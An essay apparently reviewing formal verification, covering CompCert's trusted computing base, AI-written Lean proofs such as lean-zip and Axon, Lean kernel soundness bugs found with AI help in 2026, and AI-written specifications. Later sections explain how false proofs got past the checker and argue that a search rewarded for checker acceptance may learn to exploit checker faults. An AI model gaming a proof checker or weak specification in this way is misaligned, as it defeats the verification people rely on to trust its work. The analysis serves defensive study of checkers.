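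The word "allowed" is there because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as which function argument to compute first. "Improves on" covers programs with no defined meaning. If a program reads past the end of an array, the C standard permits anything to happen, so whatever the compiled code does from then on counts as an improvement.

Observable behaviour consists of the program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked as volatile (often used to communicate with devices), and whether and how it ends. It does not include running time or memory use. A compiler could therefore satisfy the theorem while turning a comparison that always checks all 16 secret bytes into one that stops at the first mismatch.

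CompCert compiles C to assembly code in 15 passes, and Leroy's team proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour. The proofs combine like the stages of a refinement. According to the manual, they cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The unproved part includes some early simplifications of the C source and the final assembling and linking.

The theorem compares the behaviour of a C program with that of its assembly translation, so it needs a semantics for C and one for the assembly code of each kind of processor. These semantics make up CompCert's specification. The seL4 team had to decide what a kernel should do, but Leroy's team could start from the existing C standard and processor manuals. Still, somebody had to translate those English documents into logic, and no proof can show that the translation is right. If the semantics of C differs from what programmers understand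 by C, CompCert will preserve a meaning that the programmer didn't intend. If the semantics of the assembly code is wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee how the compiled program will behave on a real processor.

### Random testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong. The main difficulty was generating programs with only one correct output, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and leaves another 52 kinds of choice to the compiler.

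In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Some bugs only made the compiler crash, but every compiler they tested also silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

Testing also found bugs in CompCert. One test function checked whether −1 is at most "1 && x", an expression that is always 0 or 1. It should have returned true, but when compiled with version 1.6 for PowerPC processors, it returned false. The compiler had apparently treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

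Another problem came from the description of the PowerPC. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset cannot go below −32,768. The semantics set no limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler would reject offsets outside the range, which it did.

By early 2011, Csmith had found wrong-code errors in every compiler tested except CompCert's development version, despite about six years of processor time spent on it. Yang and colleagues found it striking that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimization takes place.

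The comparison with 325 bugs is not quite fair, since that number includes crashes, and Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM. Csmith also could not yet generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not have found errors in how compilers handle these features.

Regehr, one of the study's four authors, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no miscompilations. With their optimizers off, GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) did almost as well, and the only error was GCC's. But CompCert's code is faster than their unoptimized code, and Regehr expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimizers on. So the proof seems to have let CompCert do some optimization without the errors that usually come with it.

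### Bugs outside the proof

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the parts of CompCert that users have to trust and the errors that people had found in them.

The proof ends with a data structure that represents assembly instructions, and unverified code prints this structure as text for an assembler. For a while, this code printed the arguments in the wrong order for some instructions that compute a × b + c in one step. Nobody noticed, because CompCert used these instructions only when a programmer asked for them. In a version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor, the code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", so two 1 bits gave 1 instead of 0. Randomly generated programs exposed this bug.

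Some entries in the data structure are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which each stand for several real instructions. Unverified code expands them, partly because CompCert's semantics cannot easily express what the real instructions do, since it treats memory as a set of separate blocks, whereas a real processor has one long row of numbered bytes. The code that expands memory copies had a faulty test for whether two registers were the same, which led to wrong code on four kinds of processor. The assembler and linker accepted the wrong code.

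CompCert also had bugs in elaboration, the step before the proof begins, in which it simplifies the C text and adds type information. In one example, a program has a global array t of three bytes. A function declares its own t of four bytes and, in the same line, another array "as large as t". Under the C standard the second array has four bytes, but CompCert gave it three. Monniaux and Boulmé count two elaboration bugs, both in corner cases that real programs rarely contain.

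Most of the bugs were in expansion and printing. Monniaux and Boulmé regard them as common software engineering problems that systematic testing would catch. The notes for the February 2026 release, AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, still list a fix to the elaboration of a C statement that chooses between several cases. (AbsInt is the company that sells CompCert.)

Researchers can also move such code inside the proof. Berard and Kreckel did this for the memory copies in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). Framatome, a nuclear engineering company, uses CompCert to compile the software that shuts down reactors in an emergency. That software copies many small pieces of data, and CompCert's code for this was slow. Improving the unverified expansion would have been risky, so Berard and Kreckel replaced it with a proved one that merges neighbouring copies and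 moves more bytes at a time. On 82 of Framatome's processors, the routines that read in signals ran on average 1.64 times as fast. A small unverified step still translates each elementary copy into instructions. The change is not yet part of Framatome's product, and Berard and Kreckel do not expect a proved compiler to remove the need to test the complete safety system.

Aviation authorities have begun to accept CompCert's proof as evidence in certification. CompCert's website announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use on a new avionics computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft. This was the first time a manufacturer could claim certification credit for critical avionics software because of the compiler it used. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that the credit counts towards one certification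 objective, which is to show that properties of the source code also hold of the machine code.

### Linking, and why seL4 doesn't rely on CompCert

CompCert's theorem originally applied only to what Monniaux and Boulmé call a "closed world", a program that CompCert compiles as a single module. Most large C projects consist of many files, which programmers compile separately and then link. Version 2.7 extended the theorem to this case in 2016. While working out the extended proof, researchers found two bugs in version 2.4.

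One of them affected a program in two files. The first file sets x to 1, writes 0 through a constant pointer p, and prints x + x. The second file makes p point to x. The program should print 0, but it printed 2. When CompCert compiled the first file, its analysis of read-only memory in effect ruled out that p could point to x, so the compiler kept using the value 1 for x.

The proof about this analysis was valid for programs in a single module. Verified code can still go wrong when people use it outside the conditions of its theorem, which qualifies Monniaux and Boulmé's finding that none of the known problems were in the verified parts of CompCert.

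The second bug, which did not depend on linking, came from an axiom in CompCert's proof. CompCert calls helper functions for some conversions, and the axiom was that it always found the right ones. A program could make the axiom false by defining its own function with a helper's name. If that function always returned 3, converting 5.0 to a whole number gave 3.

The theorem still doesn't cover code from other compilers. For example, a 64-bit register may hold a 32-bit number, and compilers differ on whether the other 32 bits must be zero. If CompCert's code relies on zeros and another compiler's code leaves arbitrary bits, the combined program may compute the wrong result. CompCert's developers document the known differences, but they found them by reading and comparing, not by proof.

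The seL4 team had a similar worry about C. Its proof uses the team's own semantics of C, written in Isabelle, while CompCert's proof uses another, written in Rocq. The two theorems combine into one about the machine code only if the two semantics agree on the kernel's code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser as explaining that the team cannot be certain they do, and that the two proofs also use different logics. The team therefore checks GCC's output against its own semantics.

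The two descriptions of C differ partly because they serve different purposes. CompCert has to compile all kinds of C programs, so its semantics stays close to the C standard, in which a program gets extra memory by calling the library function malloc. A kernel hands out memory itself, and some of the ways it does this are undefined behaviour under the standard. CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing for a program with undefined behaviour. CompCert might well still translate the kernel as intended, but the seL4 developers doubt they could prove that the theorem applies to it.

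seL4 was compiled with CompCert as an experiment in about 2012, which exposed bugs in the unverified code. In one, a 4,096-byte structure had to fill exactly one page of memory, but nothing in the code required it to start at the beginning of a page. GCC had always happened to put it there.

### Registers wrongly described as unchanged

Errors in the description of a processor are harder to find than a misprinted instruction because the code they affect may still work. AbsInt's release notes, *CompCert 3.5* (2019), list two such errors. The PowerPC description misstated how the processor computes an address from register 0, and the x86 description misstated how comparing floating-point numbers sets one of the processor's flags. In both cases CompCert generated correct code, but the code "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

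Monniaux and Boulmé explain how an error of this kind could do harm later. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of registers. The real instructions behind a pseudo-instruction often need a register for intermediate results, and they overwrite whatever it contained. CompCert's semantics therefore lists which registers each pseudo-instruction may overwrite. This list and the code that expands the pseudo-instruction are in separate files, so the developers have to keep them consistent by hand. On 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, the list left out registers that the expansion overwrote.

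No released version seems to have produced wrong code because of this, since CompCert never kept anything it still needed in those registers. But one of them holds the return address, the place in the program where the processor should continue when a function finishes.

When one function calls another, the call puts a new return address in this register. A function that makes calls must therefore save the old address at the start and restore it at the end. A leaf function, which calls nothing, doesn't need to, so many compilers skip these steps to make it faster. CompCert did this only on the PowerPC, and only partially.

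Suppose somebody had added this optimization for RISC-V. A leaf function starts with the return address 4000 in the register, then executes a pseudo-instruction that uses the register for an intermediate result and leaves 72 there. The function then jumps to address 72 and the program probably crashes. According to the description, however, the pseudo-instruction doesn't change the register, so the register still contains 4000 and the function returns correctly. The developer could have proved the optimization correct, and the proof checker would have correctly accepted the proof.

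The KVX processor has a load instruction that returns 0 if the program has no access to the address, where an ordinary load would stop the program. In the original description, this load returned 0 for any address that is invalid in CompCert's semantics, which includes the byte just after the end of a block of memory. But the real processor checks access only for whole pages. If a block of 16 bytes shares a page with other data, reading the seventeenth byte returns whatever is there. An optimizer could have proved that the value is 0 and relied on it. The developers changed the description to make the value undefined, so that no proof can depend on it.

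CompCert also assumes that malloc always succeeds, because memory in its semantics is infinite. On a real machine, malloc returns a null pointer when there is no memory left, and careful programmers check for it. In the semantics this check never finds a null pointer, so an optimizer could delete it, and the deletion could be proved to preserve the program's behavior. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization in CompCert that does this. Other researchers have built a version with finite memory, but they had to extend the semantics substantially.

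### What a strong optimizer would do with such errors

If a description lists a register as overwritten when it isn't, the compiler avoids the register unnecessarily, and the code may be slower. If it omits a register that is overwritten, the compiler treats that register as free. A search for the fastest provably correct code gains nothing from the first kind of error but will tend to exploit the second, because a free register can save a slow access to memory.

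CompCert's good record comes from a cautious optimizer. The code it generates is about 10% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level, and it does not optimize loops. An error in the description of a language or machine can stay harmless for years under such a compiler, then cause bugs once a superoptimizer searches through millions of programs. So the number of bugs users have met so far is a poor guide to how accurate the description must be for a much stronger optimizer.

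One precaution is to run the optimized code on a real processor and compare its output with that of a slower version. This would catch a function that returns to address 72, but it might miss an error that affects only a few inputs. Another is to test the description itself. Monniaux and Boulmé think this should be the main way to increase trust in CompCert, and mention a formal description of ARM processors that researchers have tested against Arm's own validation suite. CompCert can't use that description directly because its own model of the processor is more abstract. Both precautions rely on knowledge of the machine from outside the formal system, though only the engineers need that knowledge.

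A compiler from 2026 shows how easily such knowledge goes missing. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for a small language similar to Fortran. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the compiler and its proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Each time an optimization changes a program, it must supply a certificate that the change preserves behaviour. A checker that has been proved correct discards the change if the certificate is wrong, so Rinard could adopt new optimizations without reading them. When he asked for ways to speed up the generated code, the agent proposed a different rule for allocating registers and implemented it within minutes, making some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast.

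Tests had earlier found a bug in the register allocation. The compiler stored values in register x18, which is an ordinary register in the hardware but is reserved by macOS. Rinard noticed that a model of the processor had no obvious place for this rule, so a proof of correctness could easily have missed it. He had the compiler check that it never uses x18 or two other reserved registers.

Axon's semantics also differs from the processor in a way that Rinard knows about. The semantics describes the instruction for a × b + c as a multiplication followed by an addition, with rounding after each, but the processor rounds only once, at the end. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0 in the semantics, because 1.21 is rounded to 1.2 before the subtraction, while the processor would give 0.01.

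The agent wrote the semantics as well, about 200 lines for the language and 500 for the processor. Rinard looked through them and thought they seemed "broadly plausibly correct", but he did not audit them rigorously.

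## AI-written proofs and the soundness of the checker

Language models did much of the proof work in several recent projects, including the Axon compiler. According to Kleppmann, this kind of work had kept companies from verifying their software.

Move, a programming language for smart contracts, has a borrow checker that rejects programs that might misuse references to data. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers reported that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had formalized the borrow checker in Lean and proved it correct in 27 working days. The result was 39,000 lines long, and the estimate without AI was five to six months. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies. The reasoning about function calls took two days.

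### Langley's table proofs

Adam Langley's decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format, shows in more detail what the models prove. Zstandard saves space partly by using fewer bits for common symbols, and the decompressor decodes them with a table of states. In Langley's example, the table has 16 states for the four symbols A, B, C and D. Each state has a symbol, a number of bits to read, and a baseline. State 5, for instance, has the symbol B, two bits to read, and the baseline 8. In that state, the decompressor outputs B and, if the next two bits are 10 (binary for 2), moves to state 8 + 2 = 10.

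The published standard contains an algorithm for building this table from the frequencies of the symbols, along with three sample tables. Langley implemented the algorithm and used the samples as tests. He then had language models prove four properties of every table that his function returns:

- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its frequency.
- Every step leads to a state that exists.
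- For each symbol that occurs, and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

A fast decompressor relies on the third property to avoid reading outside the table. The compressor needs the fourth because it works through the data backwards. At each step it has the next state and must find a state for the preceding symbol that leads there.

ImperialViolet reports that several language models can prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change some of Langley's code because he had written it in a style that is hard to reason about in Lean. He confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no "sorry".

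The four properties still don't determine the table. States 11 and 15 both belong to B and read one bit. State 11 leads to state 0 or 1, and state 15 leads to 2 or 3. If a faulty function swapped these destinations, all four properties would still hold, but the decompressor would decode ordinary Zstandard files incorrectly. The theorem also holds for a function that never returns a table. The sample tables would probably expose either fault, so a few tests catch what the specification misses here.

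Langley argues that once a theorem is the right one, only the existence of a proof matters, so nobody has to read what the models wrote. He mentions two exceptions. Some proofs make the checker use enormous amounts of memory, and people structure proofs so they can repair them after the code changes. Repairs took the seL4 team a lot of work, and language models might make them easy. Langley expects proofs like his to be standard within a year, though he warns that the effort may grow too fast as systems get larger.

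Larger proofs also run into a scaling problem that has little to do with AI. Andres Erbsen, who works on verification at Google, reduced it to a toy program that reads a number b, sets a to b, and then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b. Each round leaves a equal to b, because 2b − b = b, so a person can see how the program ends however many rounds there are. But with Lean's usual tactics, the time needed for the proof grew faster than the length of the program. Lean's developers have since written a framework in which the time grows only in proportion to the program's length, at least up to 1,000 rounds.

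Apart from Langley's attempt at larger assembly routines, all these projects succeeded. People are more likely to write about successes, so the projects show what models can do but not how often they fail when given a specification.

### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

Langley took the idea from lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. Ten AI agents built lean-zip and proved theorems about it without human help, according to Kiran Gopinathan's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original. In the version that Lean's developers presented in June, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

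This theorem would also hold if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, because the data would still come back intact. So it does not imply that compression saves any space.

The round-trip theorem also doesn't imply that other programs can read lean-zip's files. Suppose the agents had misread the standard and put the two bytes of some number in the wrong order, both when writing files and when reading them. The mistakes would cancel out in a round trip, but lean-zip and other programs could not open each other's files. The theorem doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a file that lean-zip's compressor would never produce, such as a damaged file or one prepared by an attacker.

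Besides the round trip, the agents' proofs cover the code for DEFLATE (the format of the compressed data), Huffman coding (which gives common symbols shorter codes) and CRC32 (a checksum that detects damaged files). Their library, lean-zip, also passed zlib's test suite, which functions that return their input unchanged would presumably fail. The tests are evidence that lean-zip uses the same format as other software, but unlike the round-trip theorem, they cover only the files in the suite.

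A formal version of the standard would allow a proof of that too. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq (now Rocq) and considered it the main contribution of his doctoral thesis. With it, one can require the decompressor to agree with the standard on every file, which rules out both the idle functions and the matching misreadings. Senjak also proved that a compressor and a decompressor were inverse to each other, and as far as he knew, this was the first such proof. As with CompCert's description of C, no proof can show that the formal version matches the English standard, so Senjak relied on testing for that.

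### Fuzzing lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many malformed, to look for bugs. In April 2026 Gopinathan gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip to attack. He had removed all the theorems and documentation because he thought evidence that the code was verified might make the agent stop early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and other tools checked the code for memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. Those runs could not have covered even every four-byte file, since there are about 4.3 billion of them.

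The agent did find two bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive, so an extremely large number made it crash. The ordinary unzip program does check. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved no theorems about the archive reader.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To make room for an array, the runtime added a few bytes to the requested length. For lengths close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to a small one, just as 3 + 1 gives 0 on Hoare's toy machine. The runtime reserved far too little memory, so the program could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug, and Gopinathan's post links to a proposed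 fix. A proof about lean-zip assumes that the runtime works, so the runtime belongs to the trusted computing base.

Gopinathan compares his result with the random testing of CompCert, where the errors were also outside the proof. The comparison is fair about where the bugs were, but the clean record in the rest of the code is probably due more to the language than to the agents' theorems. An ordinary Lean program can't write past the end of an array, even if nobody has proved anything about it. The Claude agent, which didn't know about the theorems, also credited Lean's type system.

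Memory errors in the C library zlib show the language's value. The release notes in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list several that zlib's developers fixed in 2026. One let a function write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

All these proofs depend on Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects them. If the kernel accepts a single proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. It could then accept a proof that a program which always returns the empty list sorts correctly. An optimizer that looks for the fastest program with an accepted proof would then tend to choose one that stops immediately, since nothing is faster.

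In the summer of 2026 people found several such bugs, mostly with the help of AI. On 22 July the Lean project fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that someone could exploit this bug only by writing a deliberately deceptive proof that runs its own code alongside the kernel, and that anyone doing so already had cruder ways to cheat.

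Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have believed the conjecture for nearly a century, but nobody has proved it. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

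On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel left one part of certain definitions of new data types unchecked, so an expression that made no sense could pass there. The team's own account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes this as an error in the program rather than in the logic that the kernel is supposed to implement.

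Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was already fixed in the current version. Lean's kernel ignored the expression completely, so the disproof could contain whatever would get past nanoda. Kumar believes the two bugs came together by coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation for the timing, that models have become strong enough to find such bugs.

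In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find another fault, in how the kernel stored its earlier decisions about which expressions are equal. The kernel sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. If it had found that x equals y and that y equals z, it would treat x and z as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order in which it compared expressions, and an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of a contradiction. The developers changed the kernel to store results only for pairs it had actually compared.

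The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes this fix and several others. In one case, when the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it. The developers corrected this, then found a copy of the faulty code in another part of the kernel.

Another bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. On a machine with enough free memory, this count could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. An attacker could have built on this to prove a contradiction. The checker could therefore accept a false proof because of the machine it ran on, even if the logic and the kernel's algorithm were both correct.

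The security company Trail of Bits found a different sort of problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and described it in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean lets a proof settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the compiled code could give a result that contradicted the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits could use this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, while a genuine formalization that Anthropic had recently announced took 13 million.

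Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on the compiler, and Lean shows this as an extra axiom when a user asks which axioms a theorem depends on. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report, and the definition and the compiled code agreed again after five days. The mistake resembles the errors in CompCert's description of processors, except that the mismatch between description and machine was inside the proof assistant.

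Lean is not unusual in having had such bugs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson says that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant he created, and in many others.

The assumption that the checker accepts only valid proofs was false for Lean several times in 2026, but it is easier to repair than the assumption that the specification captures what people want. Everyone agrees that a checker must not accept a contradiction, so a short proof of one is enough to show that there is a bug. The Lean team needed no information about users or their businesses to fix it, which is partly why the fix took an hour.

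The seL4 Foundation advises people to worry about other assumptions before the checker. This is sensible for honest human proofs, but less so for proofs from a search whose only goal is acceptance by the checker. Selsam's models and Trail of Bits were testing Lean for faults, so their results show what models can find when people direct them to examine the code. With the Collatz disproof, the model may have looked for a fault or found one while attempting the problem, and a user who received only the finished proof could not easily tell which.

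Thompson's search scored circuits on a real chip, and the circuit it found used effects that the chip's digital rules leave out. A system that searches for proofs is also scored by a real program running on a real computer, so it may find ways to score well that don't exist in the designer's description.

### Independent checkers

The usual remedy is to run the same proof through a second checker written by other people. Lean can export a finished proof as a file that other programs can read without Lean's own software. Available checkers include nanoda and lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

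Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, comparator, for untrusted proofs. Lean's manual reserves it for "high risk scenarios", such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits the harm any hidden code can do. It then replays the exported proof outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both.

The kernel bugs of 2026 show why the external checker matters. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts that summer's kernel fixes by whether the bugs affected users of comparator. Several bugs, including Hulin's, could be exploited only if the dishonest code ran in the same process as the kernel, so the sandbox was enough to block them. Others, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could still be exploited after the proof was exported, so comparator would have accepted a false proof if it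 had used Lean's kernel alone.

A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Nanoda rejected both false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the stored equalities, and the overflowing count did not affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But it accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions. The developers believe lean4lean would have rejected that one. The Collatz bug did not affect the current nanoda, but lean4lean shared it with the kernel because its treatment of data types is translated from the kernel's code. Requiring the kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all to accept a proof would have stopped the false proof that used the Collatz bug and, if the developers are right, the one that exploited the test for propositions.

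The Lean Kernel Arena website compares proof checkers by running each on valid proofs, which it must accept, and false ones, which it must reject. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda, an experimental modification of the checker nanoda, rejected all 49 false proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. This score is reassuring only about kinds of error that somebody has already thought of. Because sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda, a proof that fools one may well fool the other, so running both adds less protection than running two independently written checkers.

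It also matters when the second checker runs. If a system is rewarded during training whenever Lean and nanoda both accept its proof, it may learn to exploit any faults they have. A checker that is not used in the search gives the system no feedback, so a false proof could get past it only by luck or through knowledge of its code. People who train provers could therefore reserve one checker for the final inspection.

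The developers have responded by fixing individual faults and making the kernel stricter. Lean now checks some of the rules that the kernel generates for new data types, which it previously accepted unchecked. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), for the September release, mentions a series of additional checks and three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. Nobody knows how many faults remain. Many of those found so far were in the complicated code that handles new data types. The 300-line checker for Metamath has no such code, but because it is so simple, people have to spell out more in their proofs.

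### Narrow provers and general models

The closed-domain argument would matter most for AI risk if narrow systems that had learned only from formal rules and their own attempts could do this work. According to the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, Google DeepMind's specialized prover AlphaProof proved statements in Lean at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model designed for proving theorems in Lean. But DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, so even this specialized prover started with what a model learns from human writing.

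The larger software projects used general-purpose models. Lean's developers say a "general-purpose AI" wrote lean-zip, Claude worked on Axon and the Move borrow checker, and Langley used models available with a cheap subscription.

One likely reason is that these jobs involve more than searching for proofs. A prover like AlphaProof receives a statement and looks for a proof. The agents that produced lean-zip had to reproduce the behaviour of a C library in another language and work out which intermediate theorems would lead to the main one. Langley's models rewrote his code to make proofs about it easier. A general model could plan such a project and leave the individual proofs to a narrow prover, but the general model would still do most of the programming.

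The systems that now program best under a specification know a great deal about people, companies and computers. This counts against the strong claim, that a system that programs well this way will lack a world model, but it is consistent with the weak claim, that such a system doesn't need one. AI companies already have general models that can write proofs, so they have little reason to spend money on finding out how far a narrow system would get. This may explain the scarcity of narrow systems that write whole verified programs as much as any technical obstacle does.

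The searches for bugs show how outside knowledge can enter a formal task. The Claude agent that attacked lean-zip modelled its files on past attacks on zlib. Kumar's model could have learned about a weakness in the checker from the report about nanoda, whereas a prover trained only on formal search would have had to discover it by trial and error.

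## Whether AI can write the specification

Langley chose the four properties of his tables himself, and the language models only had to prove them. Kleppmann expected choosing such properties to become the difficult part, and he hoped AI could help with that too. An AI that did it well would take over the specifier's job, which, according to the relocation argument, requires knowledge of the world.

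The AI would start from a request in ordinary language and write a precondition and a postcondition. Requests are often ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], the user might want [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], with only the numbers that occur once. Each reading has a clear formal specification, so logic can't determine which one the user meant.

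### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

Even a clear request leaves room for mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search problem to show where they occur. Given a number k and a list of numbers in ascending order, possibly with repeats, the program should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k does not occur. For k = 20 and the list [10,20,20,20,30], it should return 1.

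A postcondition that only requires k to be at the returned position is too weak. If k is 20, it also accepts position 3, so a program that returns the position of the last 20 would pass. A postcondition that doesn't allow −1 is too strong. If k is 24, which isn't at any position, no answer satisfies the postcondition, so a correct program fails.

The effect is reversed for preconditions, because a precondition limits the inputs that the program has to handle. If it requires every number to be larger than the one before, lists with repeats are excluded, and a program that goes wrong on [10,20,20,20,30] passes. If the precondition leaves out ascending order altogether, the program must also find the 2 in [3,2,3]. A fast search that relies on the order to skip most of the list would then fail verification, even though it is right for every list the user has.

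People will usually notice a specification that is too strong, because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. One that is too weak produces a successful proof. (Papers in this field use the words "sound" and "complete" for the two virtues, but Lahiri uses them in the opposite sense to Agarwal and colleagues.)

### Scoring a specification

Researchers can compare an AI's specification with a reference specification written by an expert. Some benchmarks require a proof that the two are equivalent, but the prover may fail to find one even when they are. Experts are also expensive and make mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list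 would satisfy it.

Test cases revealed this error. A tester checks that the specification accepts an input with its correct output, then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects it. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the specification should accept [2,3] and reject [2], but GPT-4's version accepts both. The tester can run these tests before anyone writes the program.

The check is only as good as the wrong outputs it uses, which some researchers get from deliberately broken programs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the operators in correct solutions to 164 small programming tasks and collected ten wrong outputs per task from the altered programs.

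Agarwal and colleagues used real mistakes from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Contestants there can attack a solution that has passed the official tests by submitting an input meant to break it. If the attack works, the output is a wrong answer from a program that somebody thought was correct. If the website rejects the input as invalid, the researchers can use it to test preconditions.

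A specification may also be hard to test because a computer can't run it, for example if it contains the words "for every whole number". Yang, Li and colleagues turned each test into a theorem and asked a language model to prove it in Rocq. A proof that the specification accepts a wrong output is conclusive, but a failed attempt at a proof shows little. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored best in their benchmark, with acceptable specifications for 28% of the tasks. But when the same model tried to prove the tests for specifications written by human experts, only 30% of those specifications passed all the tests they should have. The low score therefore mostly reflects how hard the proofs were.

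### Verus-SpecGym and AuXSpec

Verus-SpecGym avoids most of this difficulty. Its evaluator first uses the Verus verifier to check whether the specification accepts a test case. If this check is inconclusive, the evaluator translates the specification into an ordinary Rust program and runs it.

The benchmark has 581 Codeforces problems. An AI agent gets the problem statement, a template, the Verus documentation and three sample tests, which it can use to check its draft specification. It has a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The evaluator runs about 230 tests per problem, most of them hidden from the agent. These tests include valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs. A specification counts as correct only if it gets every test right.

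Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the evaluator had tested only cases that a specification should accept. So for almost one problem in five, its specification accepted all of those cases but also at least one it should have rejected. For instance, one model's specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common divisor when the problem asked for pairs without one.

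GPT-5.3-Codex could often write the program when it could not write the specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model solved 153 of 187 problems in Python after writing wrong specifications for all of them. Each problem had a single right answer for each input. When asked to judge its own specifications, the model approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

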